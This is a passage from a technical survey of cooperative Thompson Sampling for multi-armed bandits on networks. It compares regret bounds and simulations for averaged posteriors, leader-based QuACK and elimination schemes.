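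Any Thompson Sampling agent can misjudge an arm through bad luck, which leads to a bounded number of extra pulls. On a network, the uneven weights also distort the estimate by an amount of order Ñ/n. This distortion stops mattering once it is small compared with the margin x_k − μ_k, which is proportional to ε for small ε. The network may therefore pull the arm something like Ñ/ε times before its estimates are reliable. Per agent, this has the same form as the 8/ε part of the network term.

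The remainder comes from the posterior for the best arm, arm 1. Let p be the probability that an agent's draw for arm 1 exceeds y_k. When every other draw is at most y_k, the agent pulls arm 1 if its draw exceeds y_k, and can pull arm k only if it does not. Hence the chance of pulling arm k in this way is at most (1−p)/p times the chance of pulling arm 1, so the agent makes on average at most (1−p)/p such pulls of arm k for each pull of arm 1.

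For an agent learning alone, these terms add up to a constant. In the worst case, the best arm fails on its first F pulls, so its posterior is Beta(1, F+1) and p is (1−y_k)^(F+1). Then 1/p grows exponentially with F, but the probability of such a run, (1−μ_1)^F, shrinks faster than 1/p grows because y_k is below μ_1. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Agrawal and Goyal (2011) proved that the regret for two arms is at most of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³, so the part that does not depend on T is polynomial in 1/Δ.

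Overcounting upsets this balance. If each early failure counts c times, p falls to (1−y_k)^(cF+1), while the probability of the failures is still (1−μ_1)^F. With a best mean of 0.5 and y_k = 0.41, 1/p grows faster than the probability of the failures falls if c is above about 1.3. The growth can continue until the true number of pulls of arm 1 is much larger than the error in the counts, which takes on the order of Ñ pulls. A worst-case bound on the expected value of 1/p is therefore exponential in Ñ.

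The lemma from which Lalitha and Goldsmith derive the remainder gives a bound that is exponential in Ñ even at ε = 1, although the remainder looks constant there when written as O(1/ε^Ñ).

### Why the bound is optimal in the limit

Fix the network and ε, divide the bound by ln T, and let T grow. The network term and the remainder vanish, because neither depends on T, and ln(NT)/ln T tends to 1. What is left is (1+ε)² · Σ_k Δ_k / (N · d(μ_k, μ_1)). The theorem holds for every ε > 0, so ε can now go to zero as well, and

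lim R(T)/ln T ≤ (1/N) · Σ_k Δ_k / d(μ_k, μ_1).

The two limits have to come in this order, because for any fixed T the bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

The right-hand side is C/N, where C is the Lai–Robbins sum, and no scheme can do better on average. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* obtains the same order of ln T/N per agent for a complete graph, from an older lower bound by Anantharam and colleagues. (*Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (2022) is about networks with dishonest members, but it uses the honest, fully connected case as its benchmark.)

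The limit does not depend on the spectral gap. A ring and a complete graph of the same size have the same leading constant, and the shape of the network affects only how long the agents take to get near it. DDUCB's bound also has this property, unlike coop-UCB's.

### An average, and no named agent

The theorem bounds only the average regret per agent, because the part of the proof that handles lucky draws counts pulls by the whole network until the total reaches a threshold, and one agent could make all of them. For any one agent, the theorem therefore guarantees only N times the average bound. The leading term of that guarantee is C·ln(NT), which is larger than the C·ln T for an agent learning alone.

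If the agents are on a ring or a complete graph and all have the same weights and priors, then by symmetry they have the same expected regret, so the bound on the average applies to each of them. On a star, where one hub is linked to all the other agents, the same argument shows that the outer agents have equal expected regret, but it doesn't rule out that the hub's is much higher or lower.

Theorems for other algorithms do apply to individual agents. *Decentralized Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms for Homogeneous Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Mulle and colleagues, 2021) analyses network versions of UCB and of KL-UCB, which replaces UCB's bonus with a bound based on the KL divergence. Any agent with at least one neighbour has lower asymptotic regret than it would running the same algorithm alone. Barnea and colleagues bound every agent's regret at finite T for an algorithm that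 eliminates arms one after another.

### The bound at 10,000 rounds

An instance with 64 agents, one arm of mean 0.5 and sixteen of mean 0.1 shows how large the theorem's bound can be over a run of practical length. The gaps sum to 6.4. The complete graph with equal weights is the best case for the network term, because λ_2 is 0 and the spectral gap is 1. Even on this graph, the network term at ε = 1 is 27 × ln 64 × 6.4, or about 719, while the leading term for isolated Thompson Sampling is about 160. The network term alone allows each agent about 112 pulls of every inferior arm, while an isolated agent needs about 25.

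Other values of ε do not rescue the bound. The table leaves out the remainder.

| ε | Centralized term | Network term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6,468 | 6,472 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 719 | 733 |
| 4.1 | 94 | 236 | 330 |
| 10 | 439 | 144 | 583 |

The sum is smallest near ε = 4.1, where it is still about twice the isolated figure. Changing the number of agents doesn't help much either. At ε = 1 the network term is 173 · ln N, which alone exceeds 160 with three or more agents, and with two agents the two terms sum to about 464. The network term of the bound rises as the network grows, even though the ideal regret per agent falls.

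The network term does not depend on T, so cooperation must be better in a long enough run. With ε = 1, the sum of the two terms drops below the isolated leading term when ln T exceeds 44, at about 2 × 10^19 rounds. With the best ε, about 3.2, this happens at around 20 billion rounds.

These figures make the theorem look stronger than it is, because they omit the remainder. Even without the appendix's factor of 4, Ñ is 64 × ln 64, or 266, on the complete graph. If the remainder grew only as 1.1^Ñ, it would be about 10^11, whereas no agent can incur a regret above 4,000 in 10,000 rounds of this instance. The theorem therefore proves that cooperation wins eventually, but not that it wins at T = 10,000 or at any T that an experiment could reach.

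The instance is also easy, which puts cooperation at a disadvantage, because the network term counts a fixed number of pulls per arm while isolated agents need few pulls to recognise arms this bad. With two arms of means 0.5 and 0.45, an isolated agent's leading term at T = 10,000 is 92. For 64 agents on a complete graph with ε = 1, the centralized and network terms total 14. Without the remainder, the theorem would show a more than sixfold gain. On hard problems, where agents have most reason to cooperate, a better remainder would matter more than a better network term.

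### How much of this is the proof's fault

On a complete graph with equal weights, the excess comes entirely from the proof. A single merge counts every reward exactly once, so all 64 agents hold the centralized posterior after every round. The distance between their counts and the true totals is zero, but the appendix formula gives Ñ = 1,065. The overcounting behind the remainder cannot occur, and the only loss relative to the centralized benchmark comes from 64 agents choosing at once on the same data.

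Simulations on sparser graphs support the same conclusion. In Lalitha and Goldsmith's runs of the 17-arm instance, per-agent regret stays below 14 over 800 rounds on four networks, including a grid and a graph where every agent has three neighbours.

On a sparse graph some of the danger is real, but the single-agent argument overstates it. In the earlier example, an agent on the ring of 100 fails on its first pull of the best arm. Right after the first merge, that failure counts 33 times, and the chance of a draw above 0.41 is about one in 65 million. If the posterior stayed fixed, the agent would wait 65 million rounds on average for such a draw, and the argument's 1/p is this full wait. But after 100 merges the same failure counts only 4.9 times, and the expected wait is down to about 22 rounds, even if no new data has come in. The argument loses little for an isolated agent because its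 posterior for an arm changes only when it pulls that arm. On a network the posterior recovers through merging alone, and a sharper proof would have to use that.

Lalitha and Goldsmith acknowledge that their bound is loose. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues proved a tighter bound for DDUCB. On the complete graph, one averaging step mixes the data fully, so DDUCB's stage length C can be 1. Its regret bound for the 17-arm instance at T = 10,000 is then about 118 per agent. This is below the asymptotic figure of 160 for isolated Thompson Sampling, although an actual isolated agent might do somewhat better than 160.

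Both bounds are worse on a ring of 64, and the bound for averaged posteriors is much worse. DDUCB's bound is about 3,900 per agent, while the network term of Lalitha and Goldsmith's theorem is about 224,000 at ε = 1, more than 50 times as large. The difference grows on poorly connected graphs because DDUCB's extra term scales with one over the square root of the spectral gap, while the network term scales with one over the spectral gap. The difference comes partly from the algorithms, since DDUCB uses accelerated averaging, and partly from the proofs. In Lalitha and Goldsmith's own simulations, the algorithms rank in the opposite order to their bounds.

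### Bounded rewards and later work

The 2021 journal version extends the regret bound from Bernoulli rewards to all rewards in a bounded range, still in terms of the number of agents and the network's topology. Lalitha and Goldsmith claim a match with the lower bound only for Bernoulli rewards. A match is hard to get in general because the usual way to run Thompson Sampling with rewards between 0 and 1 discards information. An agent that receives a reward of 0.7 tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, then records heads as a success and tails as a failure. The recorded outcomes have the right mean and fit a Beta posterior, but they don't preserve the exact reward. Suppose one arm always pays exactly 0.5 and another always pays exactly 0.45. A learner that knew the rewards were constant could tell the arms apart after one pull of each. With the coin tosses, they look like two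 Bernoulli arms with a divergence of 0.005, and an isolated agent needs about 1,840 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds.

The journal version also reports logarithmic regret for networks in which each link fails with a fixed probability. This case is relevant to averaging because a failed link changes the weights the agents can use in that round.

Theoretical work since then has mostly turned to other algorithms, and a sharper finite-time bound for averaged posteriors does not seem to have appeared by late 2026. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (2025) combines gossip averaging with arm elimination on networks whose links appear at random. Its regret bound is of order ln T, but the part that depends on the network also grows with ln T, whereas Lalitha and Goldsmith's network term stays constant. Its agents discard an arm for good once the data rules it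 out, so the proof does not need to bound how often a posterior for the best arm produces a low draw. *Distributed Thompson sampling under constrained communication* (Zerefa, Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses Thompson Sampling without averaging posteriors. Its agents jointly search for the maximum of an unknown function by sending neighbours the points they have sampled, and each agent builds its own posterior from them. The regret bound depends on the structure of the graph and is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over problems drawn from the prior, whereas Lalitha and Goldsmith's theorem holds for every fixed set of arm means.

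## What other ways are there to run Thompson Sampling over a network?

Averaging posteriors leads to the early overcounting behind the weakest part of Lalitha and Goldsmith's bound. Agents can avoid this by sending each other their raw observations, because each can then compute an exact posterior from the data it holds. The designs below differ in how far observations travel and in who decides which arms the agents pull.

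### Sharing observations with direct neighbours

Zerefa and colleagues consider N agents that search for the maximum of an unknown function f. Each agent models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given noisy values of f, the process yields a posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) at every point x. A bandit with K Gaussian arms is the special case with K points whose values are independent.

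In every round, each agent does the following:

1. It updates its Gaussian process with all the points and rewards that it and its neighbours have collected.
2. It draws a random function from the posterior and finds the point x where that function is highest.
3. It samples f at x and receives a noisy reward y.
4. It sends the pair (x, y) to its neighbours.

Agents do not forward what they receive. Each agent counts every observation it holds exactly once and needs to know only who its neighbours are. The drawback is that an agent never learns from agents beyond its neighbours. On a ring, it learns only from itself and two others, however large the ring is and however long the run lasts.

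The theorem bounds the average Bayesian regret per pull after t rounds. Leaving aside logarithmic factors and the cost of agents choosing simultaneously, the bound is of order

√(θ / (N·t)),

where θ is the clique cover number, the smallest number of fully connected groups into which the agents can be divided. Over T rounds, this gives a per-agent regret of order √(θT/N), compared with √T for an agent learning alone. The improvement is a factor of √(N/θ), or √N on a complete graph.

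With fixed arm means, the maximum gain is close to N. It is lower here because the bound also covers problems with very small gaps. In the worst case, the arms that add the most regret have gaps just too small to detect from the data. With N times as much data, agents can detect gaps √N times smaller, so the loss per pull falls by a factor of √N.

### Why the bound depends on cliques

The proof divides the agents into θ cliques and bounds the regret inside each one. All n members of a clique hold the whole clique's data up to the previous round. For an agent with posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, let U(x) = μ(x) + √β·σ(x) be an upper confidence bound, where β grows logarithmically with t. If x* is the true maximum and x the point the agent samples, its loss splits into three parts:

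f(x*) − f(x) = [f(x*) − U(x*)] + [U(x*) − U(x)] + [U(x) − f(x)].

The true maximum f(x*) rarely exceeds its upper bound U(x*), so over the whole run the first bracket adds at most a constant.

The middle bracket is zero on average because, given the agent's data, U is fixed and Thompson Sampling draws x from the same distribution as the unknown x*. This step requires the agent to sample from the exact posterior for its data, so it would fail for averaged posteriors, which are not exact.

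The last bracket equals √β·σ(x) on average, so it measures how uncertain the agent still is about the point it chose. Every sample reduces uncertainty, and for common kinds of smooth function the sum of σ² over all n·t samples in the clique grows only logarithmically. The sum of σ then grows roughly as √(n·t), so the average loss per pull is about 1/√(n·t). Combining the cliques gives an average loss across the network of about √(θ/(N·t)).

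An agent may also receive data from neighbours outside its clique. This data can only reduce σ, so the bound remains valid, but the proof doesn't use the reduction. On a ring, the largest cliques are pairs, so the bound shows a gain of only √2, although each agent learns from its own data and that of two neighbours.

### The cost of choosing at the same time

The sum of σ² grows logarithmically when agents take turns, each choosing after it has seen the previous result. But all n members of a clique choose at once, so each lacks up to n − 1 results from the current round. A factor ξ_n accounts for this by bounding how much the missing results could shrink the variance at any point, and the regret bound grows with the square root of ξ_n.

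This factor can cancel the whole √N improvement. Suppose an arm's prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and nobody has tried the arm. The n − 1 missing pulls could reduce the variance from 1 to 1/n, so ξ_n is at least n. On a complete graph, n equals N, so the improvement disappears from the bound.

An opening phase of pure exploration solves the problem. Suppose there are K independent arms and the agents together first pull every arm N times, which takes each agent K rounds. On a complete graph, another N − 1 pulls can then change the posteriors only a little, so ξ stays below e ≈ 2.7 for any number of agents. For general functions, *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) uses an opening phase whose length is proportional to N up to logarithmic factors. Zerefa and colleagues build on its proof.

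Kandasamy and colleagues found that workers sharing all their data need no special rule to make them try different points. Workers with the same data would all choose the same point under a deterministic rule such as UCB, but independent draws from a posterior tend to differ. Adding an explicit rule for diversity gave about the same or slightly worse results on many of their problems.

Agents also don't need to spread out across different arms to achieve the same order of regret. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, analyse agents that share their random numbers as well as their data. They all draw the same sample and pull the same arm, yet Bayesian regret per agent is still of order √(KT/N).

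### Twenty agents on random graphs

Zerefa and colleagues simulated 20 agents for 50 rounds on two standard test functions, Ackley and Rosenbrock. Ackley has many local optima around a single global one, and Rosenbrock has its optimum inside a large valley. The agents communicated over random graphs in which each possible link existed with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, so an agent had 3.8, 7.6 or 11.4 neighbours on average.

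For both functions, regret was lower on the better-connected graphs, whether measured as the average loss per pull or as the gap between the optimum and the best point any agent had found. The experiment included no isolated agents, so it shows that more links help but not how much agents gain over learning alone.

The theorem guarantees only a small gain on the sparsest graphs. With 20 agents and a link probability of 0.2, the expected number of fully connected groups of four is only 0.3. Most of these graphs therefore have no clique larger than three and need at least seven cliques to cover them, which limits the gain in the bound to a factor of √(20/7), or about 1.7. The real gain may be larger, because an agent has nearly four neighbours on average and so holds almost five times as much data as it would alone.

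Direct sharing also requires a message to every neighbour in every round. For a related problem, *Distributed Learning* (Madhushani and Leonard, 2020) proposes a protocol in which the amount of communication grows only as ln T, while the group's performance stays of the same order as with full communication.

### One algorithm for the whole network

Agents can use data from beyond their neighbours if they all send their observations to one agent. In *QuACK* (Howson, Filippi and Pike-Burke, 2025), that agent, the leader, runs an ordinary single-agent bandit algorithm, which can be Thompson Sampling. The other agents, the followers, copy the leader's pulls and send their rewards back to it.

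The leader keeps a queue of unused rewards for each arm. In each round, it runs the algorithm to choose an arm. If that arm's queue holds a reward, the leader takes the reward from the queue instead of pulling the arm, updates the algorithm with it as if the reward were new, and runs the algorithm again. This repeats until the algorithm chooses an arm whose queue is empty. The leader then pulls that arm, updates the algorithm with the reward and sends the arm's name to the followers.

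A follower d hops from the leader pulls the same arm as the leader d rounds later, and its reward takes another d rounds to reach the leader. Until the first instruction arrives, the follower picks arms at random.

Here is a short run with two arms, A and B, and two followers, each one hop from the leader. The algorithm's choices are made up.

| Round | Rewards reaching the leader | Arms the algorithm chooses | Leader pulls | Followers pull | Rewards left in queues |
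|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | A | A and B (at random) | none |
| 2 | A, B | B, A, A | A | A, A | none |
| 3 | A, A | A, A, B | B | A, A | none |
| 4 | A, A | A, A, A | A | B, B | none |
| 5 | B, B | A | A | A, A | B, B |

In round 2, the algorithm first chooses B and then A, and the queues supply both rewards. When it chooses A again, the queue is empty, so the leader pulls A. After five rounds, the algorithm has made 11 decisions, although the leader has pulled an arm only five times. The network has pulled B four times, but the algorithm has chosen it only twice. The two extra rewards remain in the queue, and the algorithm will use them the next time it chooses B.

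### Why the delay costs only a constant

The guarantee holds because the algorithm behaves exactly as it would if it were learning alone, and the network pulls each inferior arm only slightly more often than the algorithm selects it.

The algorithm can use a queued reward just as it would a fresh one, because each arm's rewards are independent draws from one distribution and the order in which they reach the leader depends on distances, not on their values. Let S(n) be the algorithm's regret when it learns alone for n pulls. The network collects NT rewards and the leader uses each at most once, so the algorithm makes at most NT decisions. The inferior arms it selects therefore add at most S(NT) to the regret.

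Suppose the leader pulls an inferior arm k for the last time in round z. The leader pulls an arm only when its queue is empty, so by round z the algorithm has used every reward from arm k that has arrived. This includes everything a follower d hops away collected from the arm up to round z − d. That follower receives its last instruction to pull arm k in round z + d and never pulls it afterwards. Any of its pulls the algorithm has not used must fall between these two rounds, so there are at most 2d of them.

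Summed over all followers, the network makes at most 2D unused pulls of each inferior arm, where D is the sum of the followers' distances to the leader. Howson and colleagues have 3D in their theorem, because they count each follower's last d rounds separately:

group regret ≤ S(NT) + 3 · D · Σ_k Δ_k.

The delay thus adds an amount that does not depend on T. If the leader runs Thompson Sampling on Bernoulli rewards, the leading term of S(NT) is C·ln(NT), where C is the Lai–Robbins sum, and no scheme can have a lower one. The bound has no exponential remainder like the one in the theorem for averaged posteriors. On a complete graph with the 64 agents and 17 arms used earlier, the extra term is about 19 per agent at any horizon, while an isolated agent loses 160 in 10,000 rounds.

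Followers copy the leader, so the regret is also spread evenly among them. A follower d hops from the leader makes d random pulls and then repeats the leader's sequence, so its regret differs from the leader's by at most d times the largest gap. By contrast, in the scheme that Boursier and Perchet describe, the leader does all the exploring.

However, copying makes the network explore in large batches. In the 17-arm example, the whole network needs about 36 pulls of each inferior arm, but a single instruction from the leader produces 64 pulls. The extra rewards are useful only if the algorithm later selects that arm.

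The theorem holds for any single-agent algorithm if each reward depends only on the arm and has a finite mean. Only the leader keeps a posterior, so QuACK also avoids merging posteriors that have no closed form. In simulations, QuACK with Thompson Sampling was competitive with averaged posteriors on rings and grids and did better on large stars.

### What a leader costs

The agents must agree on a leader before they start. In general this is impossible if they are all anonymous, so each agent needs a unique identifier. Each agent can then repeatedly pass on the lowest identifier it has seen, until only one agent still holds its own.

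The choice of leader also matters, because D depends on where the leader is. The agents compute their distances to every candidate and elect the one with the smallest total distance. They use a distributed Bellman–Ford algorithm, in which each agent repeatedly tells its neighbours its current estimate of its distance from the candidate. If 64 agents test the candidates one at a time, they need more than 8,000 exchanges before they pull their first arm. They could test all candidates in parallel by sending longer messages.

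The same procedure gives each agent a fixed route to the leader. In every round, an agent sends the arm it pulled and the reward it received along this route, together with those of all agents whose routes pass through it. Agents next to the leader may therefore have to forward data from much of the network, whereas agents in the averaging algorithm send two numbers per arm regardless of the network's size.

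The leader is also a single point of failure, because followers have no posteriors of their own and the algorithm has no step for replacing a leader that fails during the run. If an agent on a route fails, it also cuts off everyone behind it. The leader would also be an easier target for an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023) considers a related leader-based algorithm whose followers always pull the arm that the leader considers best, so an attacker can mislead the whole network by misleading the leader.

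### Elimination through a central server

*Distributed Thompson Sampling* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2020) also routes information through one point, but its agents divide the arms among themselves instead of copying a leader. It has no communication graph and assumes a central server that can receive a number from every agent and broadcast one back.

The algorithm has two stages. For the first T/(NK) rounds, each agent works alone, discarding arms that look bad. The agents then divide the remaining arms among themselves and continue in phases, numbered l. In each phase, an agent does the following:

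1. It pulls each of its arms a set number of times and computes the arm's average reward.
2. It converts the average into a single success or failure by the coin toss described earlier, and adds the result to the arm's Beta posterior.
3. It draws a sample from each posterior and sends the largest to the server.
4. The server broadcasts the largest sample it has received, and the agent discards every arm whose own sample is more than 2^(−l) below it.

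Dividing the arms could make cooperation pay, because the network would collect the evidence against each bad arm only once. The stated regret bound does not show such a gain. For the whole group it is of order

Σ_agents (Σ_k ln D / Δ_k²)² + Σ_agents Σ_k ln T · ln(KT) / Δ_k,

where D is now the length of the first stage, T/(NK). The left-hand term adds up a full single-agent cost for every agent, so cooperation does not reduce it. It is also very loose. With 64 agents, 17 arms and 10,000 rounds, the first stage lasts nine rounds, which is too short to try every arm once. An agent can lose at most 3.6 in that time, but the term comes to about 49,000 per agent before constants.

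The algorithm as printed has a more serious problem: it records only one coin toss per arm per phase, however many times the agent pulled the arm. If two arms with means 0.5 and 0.45 reach phase 5, each posterior rests on five tosses and has a standard deviation of about 0.18, but the margin for discarding an arm is only 0.03. The better arm loses this comparison by more than the margin roughly 40% of the time. Only one agent holds each arm, so discarding the best arm removes it from the whole network for good. Regret then grows in proportion to T, so a logarithmic bound cannot hold for this version.

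Recording every pull would probably fix this. Each phase has on the order of 4^l·ln T pulls, so the standard deviation would fall to about a sixth of the margin at T = 10,000. Dong and colleagues only outline the proof and report no experiments, so it is unclear how a corrected version would perform. They also do not explain what happens when there are more agents than arms. In the 17-arm example, at least 47 of the 64 agents would have no arm to pull.

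The two-stage structure closely matches that of an earlier algorithm in *Distributed Bandit Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2019), which discards arms by comparing average rewards instead of posterior samples. The earlier algorithm assigns several agents to the same arm when arms are scarce, and rebalances the arms when some agents have many more than others. Its group regret is of order √(NKT·ln T), which is lower than the N·√(KT) of isolated agents by a factor of about √N, up to a logarithmic factor. The agents and the server exchange about N·ln(NK) numbers in total, regardless of T, and one of the agents can act as the server.

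It is uncertain whether adding Thompson Sampling to such a scheme would help. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023) presents another elimination algorithm with optimal regret, but reports that elimination tends to perform worse in practice than UCB or Thompson Sampling. It leaves a UCB or Thompson Sampling version with the same guarantees to future work.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What an agent sends | What the agents need | Guarantee |
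|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing (Zerefa and colleagues) | Its latest point and reward, to its neighbours in every round | A shared prior, and an opening phase to keep ξ small | Bayesian per-agent regret of order √(θT/N), up to logarithmic factors |
| Leader with queues (Howson and colleagues) | Arms and rewards towards the leader, and instructions away from it, in every round | Unique identifiers, a leader and fixed routes | Group regret of at most S(NT) + 3·D·Σ_k Δ_k, with D the sum of distances to the leader |
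| Elimination with posterior samples (Dong and colleagues) | Its largest posterior sample, to the server once per phase | A central server, and the values of N, K and T | A logarithmic bound that shows no gain and cannot hold for the algorithm as printed |
| Elimination with averages (Wang and colleagues) | Its highest average reward, to the server in most phases | A central server or an agent in that role, shared random numbers, and the values of N, K and T | Group regret of order √(NKT·ln T) |

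## Do cooperating agents beat isolated ones in simulations?

The regret bounds for averaged posteriors guarantee a gain only at horizons that no experiment could reach, so simulations are the main evidence for runs of practical length. For Thompson Sampling they favour cooperation, often by a wide margin. Most of them, however, compare one network algorithm with another and leave out agents who learn alone. The main tests of averaged posteriors had these designs:

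| Experiment | Graphs | Agents | Arm means | Isolated Thompson Sampling included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lalitha and Goldsmith, Gaussian arms | Ring, grid | 100 | One of 0.5, sixteen of 0.1 | Yes |
| Lalitha and Goldsmith, random arms | Ring | 20 and 200 | Drawn at random | Yes |
| Lalitha and Goldsmith, four graphs | Grid, complete, three or five neighbours each | 64 | One of 0.5, sixteen of 0.1 | No |
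| Howson and colleagues | Ring, grid, star | Up to 196 | One of 0.5, nine of 0.45 | No |

### A network that lost to isolated agents

In their main test, Lalitha and Goldsmith gave 100 agents 17 arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and averaged results over 1,000 runs of 5,000 rounds each. They compared averaged posteriors against coop-UCB at three settings of its exploration parameter γ, DDUCB with and without accelerated averaging, and isolated Thompson Sampling.

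Cooperation had the potential to reduce regret a lot. For Gaussian arms the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), or 0.08 here, so the leading term of an isolated agent's regret is 80 × ln 5,000, about 681. The centralized figure is 10.5 per agent. The vertical axis of the plot for the ring ends at 400, so isolated agents did better than their leading term, as they often do at this horizon.

Averaging posteriors worked best on both graphs. On the grid, Coop-UCB had higher regret than isolated agents running Thompson Sampling, so a better rule for choosing arms helped more there than sharing data among a hundred agents.

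If the agents' averages had mixed perfectly, coop-UCB's bonus would have become small enough after about one pull of each inferior arm per agent, and each agent would have lost about 7. The agents on the grid must therefore have missed nearly all of the possible gain while their averages were still uneven, either because their bonuses stayed wide or because they relied on poor estimates.

This doesn't prove that communication hurt them, because Lalitha and Goldsmith did not compare coop-UCB with isolated UCB. With the same bonus and γ close to 1, an isolated UCB agent would pull each inferior arm about 78 times in 5,000 rounds, for a regret of about 500. Coop-UCB may have had lower regret than that and still done worse than isolated Thompson Sampling. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents have no motivation to collaborate if a decentralized algorithm does not outperform its single-agent version.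 The grid result doesn't show whether coop-UCB passes that test. But someone free to choose any algorithm should compare it with the best isolated one, and by that standard coop-UCB failed on the grid.

It is also odd that this happened on the grid, which is better connected than the ring. The axis of the grid plot runs to 700, so unless the ring plot cuts off the top of a curve, some algorithm had higher regret on the grid than on the ring. It cannot be isolated Thompson Sampling, which ignores the graph. This may be because coop-UCB's bonus works poorly for agents in some positions. Positions on a ring are all equivalent, but agents at the corners of a grid have fewer neighbours than those in the middle.

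### Random arms and short runs

Sixteen identical inferior arms with a gap of 0.4 are convenient but unlikely to resemble real problems, so Lalitha and Goldsmith also drew the arm means at random. They ran a ring of 20 agents with 20 arms for 800 rounds, and a ring of 200 agents with 10 arms for 1,000 rounds. Averaging posteriors cut regret roughly tenfold relative to coop-UCB and DDUCB.

On the larger ring, the short run explains part of this advantage. With the recommended settings, a DDUCB stage there lasts 355 rounds, so rewards from the first stage don't affect other agents' choices until round 710. DDUCB's agents therefore learn almost alone for most of the run. On the ring of 20, the same wait is only 54 rounds, too short to explain much of the advantage. UCB rules also tend to explore more than Thompson Sampling, with or without a network, so not all of a tenfold cut against UCB methods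 comes from cooperation.

These runs show how agents perform during the early overcounting that weakens the regret bound. On a ring of 200 agents with weights of 1/3, a reward from the first round still counts about three times for the agent that collected it after 1,000 merges, and less than 0.05 times for an agent 75 hops away. Agents therefore put too much weight on nearby rewards throughout the run. Their average regret was still far below that of the competing methods, so this overconfidence cannot have ruined their average performance.

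### More agents and different graphs

In the simulation with 64 agents and 17 Bernoulli arms, per-agent regret stays below 14 over 800 rounds on all four graphs. The plot doesn't include isolated agents, but the leading term of an isolated agent's regret is 17.4 × ln 800, or about 116. Even if its actual regret were only half that, the networks would have cut it at least fourfold. The corresponding term for centralized learning is 3.0 per agent, so the networks may also have had some room to improve.

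Lalitha and Goldsmith also varied the number of agents from 36 to 144 on complete graphs and rings. In a similar test on rings, grids and stars, Howson and colleagues found that final group regret rose slowly with network size for averaged posteriors and for their own leader-based algorithm, QuACK, but quickly for coop-UCB and DDUCB. A slow rise in group regret means that each agent gains from a larger network. If the number of agents doubles and group regret grows by 10%, for example, per-agent regret falls by 45%. Per-agent regret would not fall in this way if the agents were isolated.

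### Links that fail

In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Lalitha and Goldsmith tested two forms of unreliable communication. In one, random pairwise gossip, only one randomly chosen pair of neighbours averaged its posteriors at a time. In the other, each link failed with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9. Regret remained logarithmic in both.

Logarithmic growth is a weak result here because isolated Thompson Sampling has it too. The more important question is how much of the gain from cooperation remains when links fail. With a failure probability of 0.9, an agent with four neighbours hears from none of them in about two rounds out of three. If agents put the weight of a failed link on their own numbers, the average communication matrix becomes 0.9 times the identity plus 0.1 times W. Its spectral gap is about a tenth of the original one, so rewards take about ten times as long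 to spread. On a well-connected graph, this delay may matter little over a long run. On a large ring, where a reward already needs thousands of merges to spread, agents would be close to learning only from their near neighbours.

*Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* reports a similar dependence for its elimination algorithm. With 16 agents, five arms and 10,000 rounds, regret grew roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that a link works. At the same p, agents on a complete graph had lower regret than agents on a grid. Rewards in these runs also differ from agent to agent, so the figures don't carry over directly. The paper also includes a test on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, whereas the simulations of averaged posteriors use only synthetic arms.

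### A leader against averaged posteriors

Howson and colleagues ran the best independent test of averaged posteriors. They used ten Bernoulli arms, one with mean 0.5 and nine with mean 0.45, and ran each algorithm 100 times on networks of up to 196 agents. Each gossip algorithm used the communication matrix its designers recommend. For averaged posteriors, they raised the likelihood to the power N, as in Lalitha and Goldsmith's theorem.

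QuACK with Thompson Sampling had similar regret to the method that averages posteriors on rings and grids of every size and on the smallest star. On larger stars QuACK had much lower regret, because with averaging each outer agent must keep nearly all its weight on its own data.

The ring result is more informative about overcounting. On a ring of 196 agents, an agent that receives a new reward counts it 65 times after one merge, while QuACK's leader must wait for rewards from up to 98 hops away. The two methods performed similarly, so overcounting seems to hurt performance about as much as the leader's delay does.

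Howson and colleagues left isolated agents out of this experiment, but such agents would very probably have done badly. Pulling each of the nine inferior arms about 1,840 times would take 16,560 pulls, more than an isolated agent has in 10,000 rounds. Over those rounds, an agent that chose at random would have a regret of 450, and an isolated Thompson Sampling agent would probably have a regret well over 100, because it would still be exploring for much of the run. QuACK's bound is far lower. The next table adds its delay term to the leading term of the centralized regret, for 196 agents and the same 10,000 rounds.

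| Graph | Total distance to the leader, in hops | Delay term per agent | Sum per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9,604 | 66 | 73 |
| Grid | 1,372 | 9 | 16 |
| Star, leader at the hub | 195 | 1 | 8 |

A gap of 0.05 is therefore a best case for cooperation. With inferior arms of mean 0.1, each pull wasted through delay on the ring would have added eight times as much regret.

The comparison also leaves out the search for the best-placed leader, which averaging posteriors does not require. This search takes more than 38,000 exchanges if 196 agents test the candidates one at a time, and it would add regret that the plots do not show if the agents had to serve users in the meantime.

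### Separating the algorithm from the communication

Howson and colleagues also ran QuACK with a UCB leader, and it had much lower regret than coop-UCB and DDUCB on every graph and at every size. Because all three are UCB methods, this comparison is better evidence about how agents share information than a comparison between Thompson Sampling and UCB. It suggests that coop-UCB did poorly on Lalitha and Goldsmith's grid at least partly because of how it averages, and not only because UCB explores too much.

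Differences in parameter settings still make the comparison harder to interpret. Howson and colleagues ran coop-UCB with γ = 1.01, a value that had worked well in earlier experiments, but took DDUCB's exploration parameter from its theorem. Values that make a proof work often cause more exploration than an algorithm needs in practice. A UCB leader using the confidence level in Howson and colleagues' theorem would also explore more than it needs to. In the long run, it would pull each arm of mean 0.45 about twice as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires, even if it knew the right noise level for rewards between 0 and 1. Thompson Sampling has no exploration parameter to set, which is a practical advantage and makes its results harder to attribute to tuning.

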